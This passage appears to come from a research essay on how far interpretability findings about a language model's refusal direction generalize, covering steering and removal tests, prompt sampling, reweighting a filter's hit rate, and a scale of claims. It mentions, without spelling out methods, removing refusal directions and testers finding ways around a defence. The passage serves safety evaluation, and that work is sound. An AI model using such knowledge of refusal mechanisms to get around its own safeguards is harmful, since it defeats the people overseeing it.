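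They also sort claims by how much causal evidence they need. Claims about associations, which a probe can establish, need the least, and claims about the average effect of an intervention such as steering need more. Counterfactual claims, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered, need the most. These seem easier to test for language models than for people, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the change made. Even then, the answer holds only for that prompt unless the researcher has a model of how the parts interact.

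Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Their standard makes it easy to find fault, because they graded the claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers may use loosely. They also cite Arditi and colleagues as an example of using causal language for purely associational evidence. This seems unfair, because Arditi and colleagues ran both steering and removal tests.

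An intervention tested on one set of prompts does not escape the sampling problem. For steering towards refusal, the estimand is

effect = average over prompts x from p of [P(refusal with αr added) − P(refusal without it)]

where α is the strength of the steering and p is the population of prompts. The intervention rules out the possibility that the direction merely accompanies refusal in those prompts. It leaves p exactly where it was. A different p can give a different effect, as Liu and colleagues found when removing their highest-ranked neurons did far less on HarmBench than on the prompts they had used to select them. And r itself came from contrast prompts, so the choice of prompts enters the calculation twice.

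The causal framework gives a good explanation of why more of the same data won't help. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a method that learns from natural variation between texts. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't recover either one separately. Similarly, a harm direction and a topic direction from AdvBench and Alpaca belong to the same equivalence class, and the remedy is again a crossed design.

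Joshi and colleagues use this argument against a more pragmatic school of interpretability, which judges methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. Success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if methods that would fail in use also fail the test. Sorting AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts is a poor test by that standard, because a direction that tracks only topic would pass it. The pragmatic view seems right for the bank's fraud detector, which runs on the same kind of messages it was tested on.

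Researchers can also use theory to decide which differences between populations matter when they extend a result. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who study politics and governance, recommends this approach. Suppose a filter's hit rate depends mainly on whether a request is a question, a command or a story. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

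| Form | Hit rate | Share of test prompts | Share of harmful requests in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 90% | one third | 20% |
| Command | 84% | one third | 20% |
| Story | 42% | one third | 60% |
| **Weighted average** | | **72%** | **60%** |

The filter catches 72% of the harmful requests in the test, but it will catch only 60% of those that users send. Weighting the hit rates by form corrects the estimate if the test stories resemble the users' stories and if form is the feature that affects the hit rate. If users also write in languages that the test left out, weighting can't correct the estimate, because the test didn't measure hit rates for those languages.

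Researchers who knew how a model recognizes harm would need to test fewer prompts, but they would still need to test some. They could predict where recognition should fail, for instance on misspelled words, and concentrate their tests there. If the failures appeared where they predicted and nowhere else, that would be better evidence of generality than results from the same number of prompts chosen without a theory. No one yet has an account of refusal complete enough to determine which future requests it covers.

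### A scale of claims

Braver and Braver (2022), in *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis*, welcome the concern about generalization but see no reason for pessimism. Their attitude is reasonable if researchers start considering claims that cover more than the prompts they tested but less than all harmful requests.

| What the claim covers | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These prompts | Scores or refusal counts for the prompts tested |
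| New prompts from the same sources | Prompts from those sources that played no part in the extraction, with an ordinary standard error |
| New sources of the same kind | Many sources that each supply harmful and harmless prompts, tests on whole sources left out, and a random slope for source |
| New topics within a stated population | All of the above, plus tests on whole topics left out and a random slope for topic |
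| Requests to one deployed system | A random sample of its traffic, labelled by people and drawn again as users change |
| Harmful requests, whoever writes them | Repeated attacks by people who know how the defence works, and an account of the mechanism that correctly predicts where it fails |

The scale measures how widely a claim applies, not how strong it is causally. A removal test on 100 new AdvBench prompts supports a causal claim about AdvBench. A probe that works on 20 left-out sources supports a much wider claim, but it shows only that the model's activations contain information about harm, which the model may not use.

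Unlike the other rows, the last row has no fixed amount of evidence that would complete it. A researcher can still report how hard people tried to get around the direction, for example that six testers who knew the direction spent 40 hours each and found four ways around it. Such a report is more useful to a developer than an average hit rate, and it doesn't require defining the population of harmful requests.
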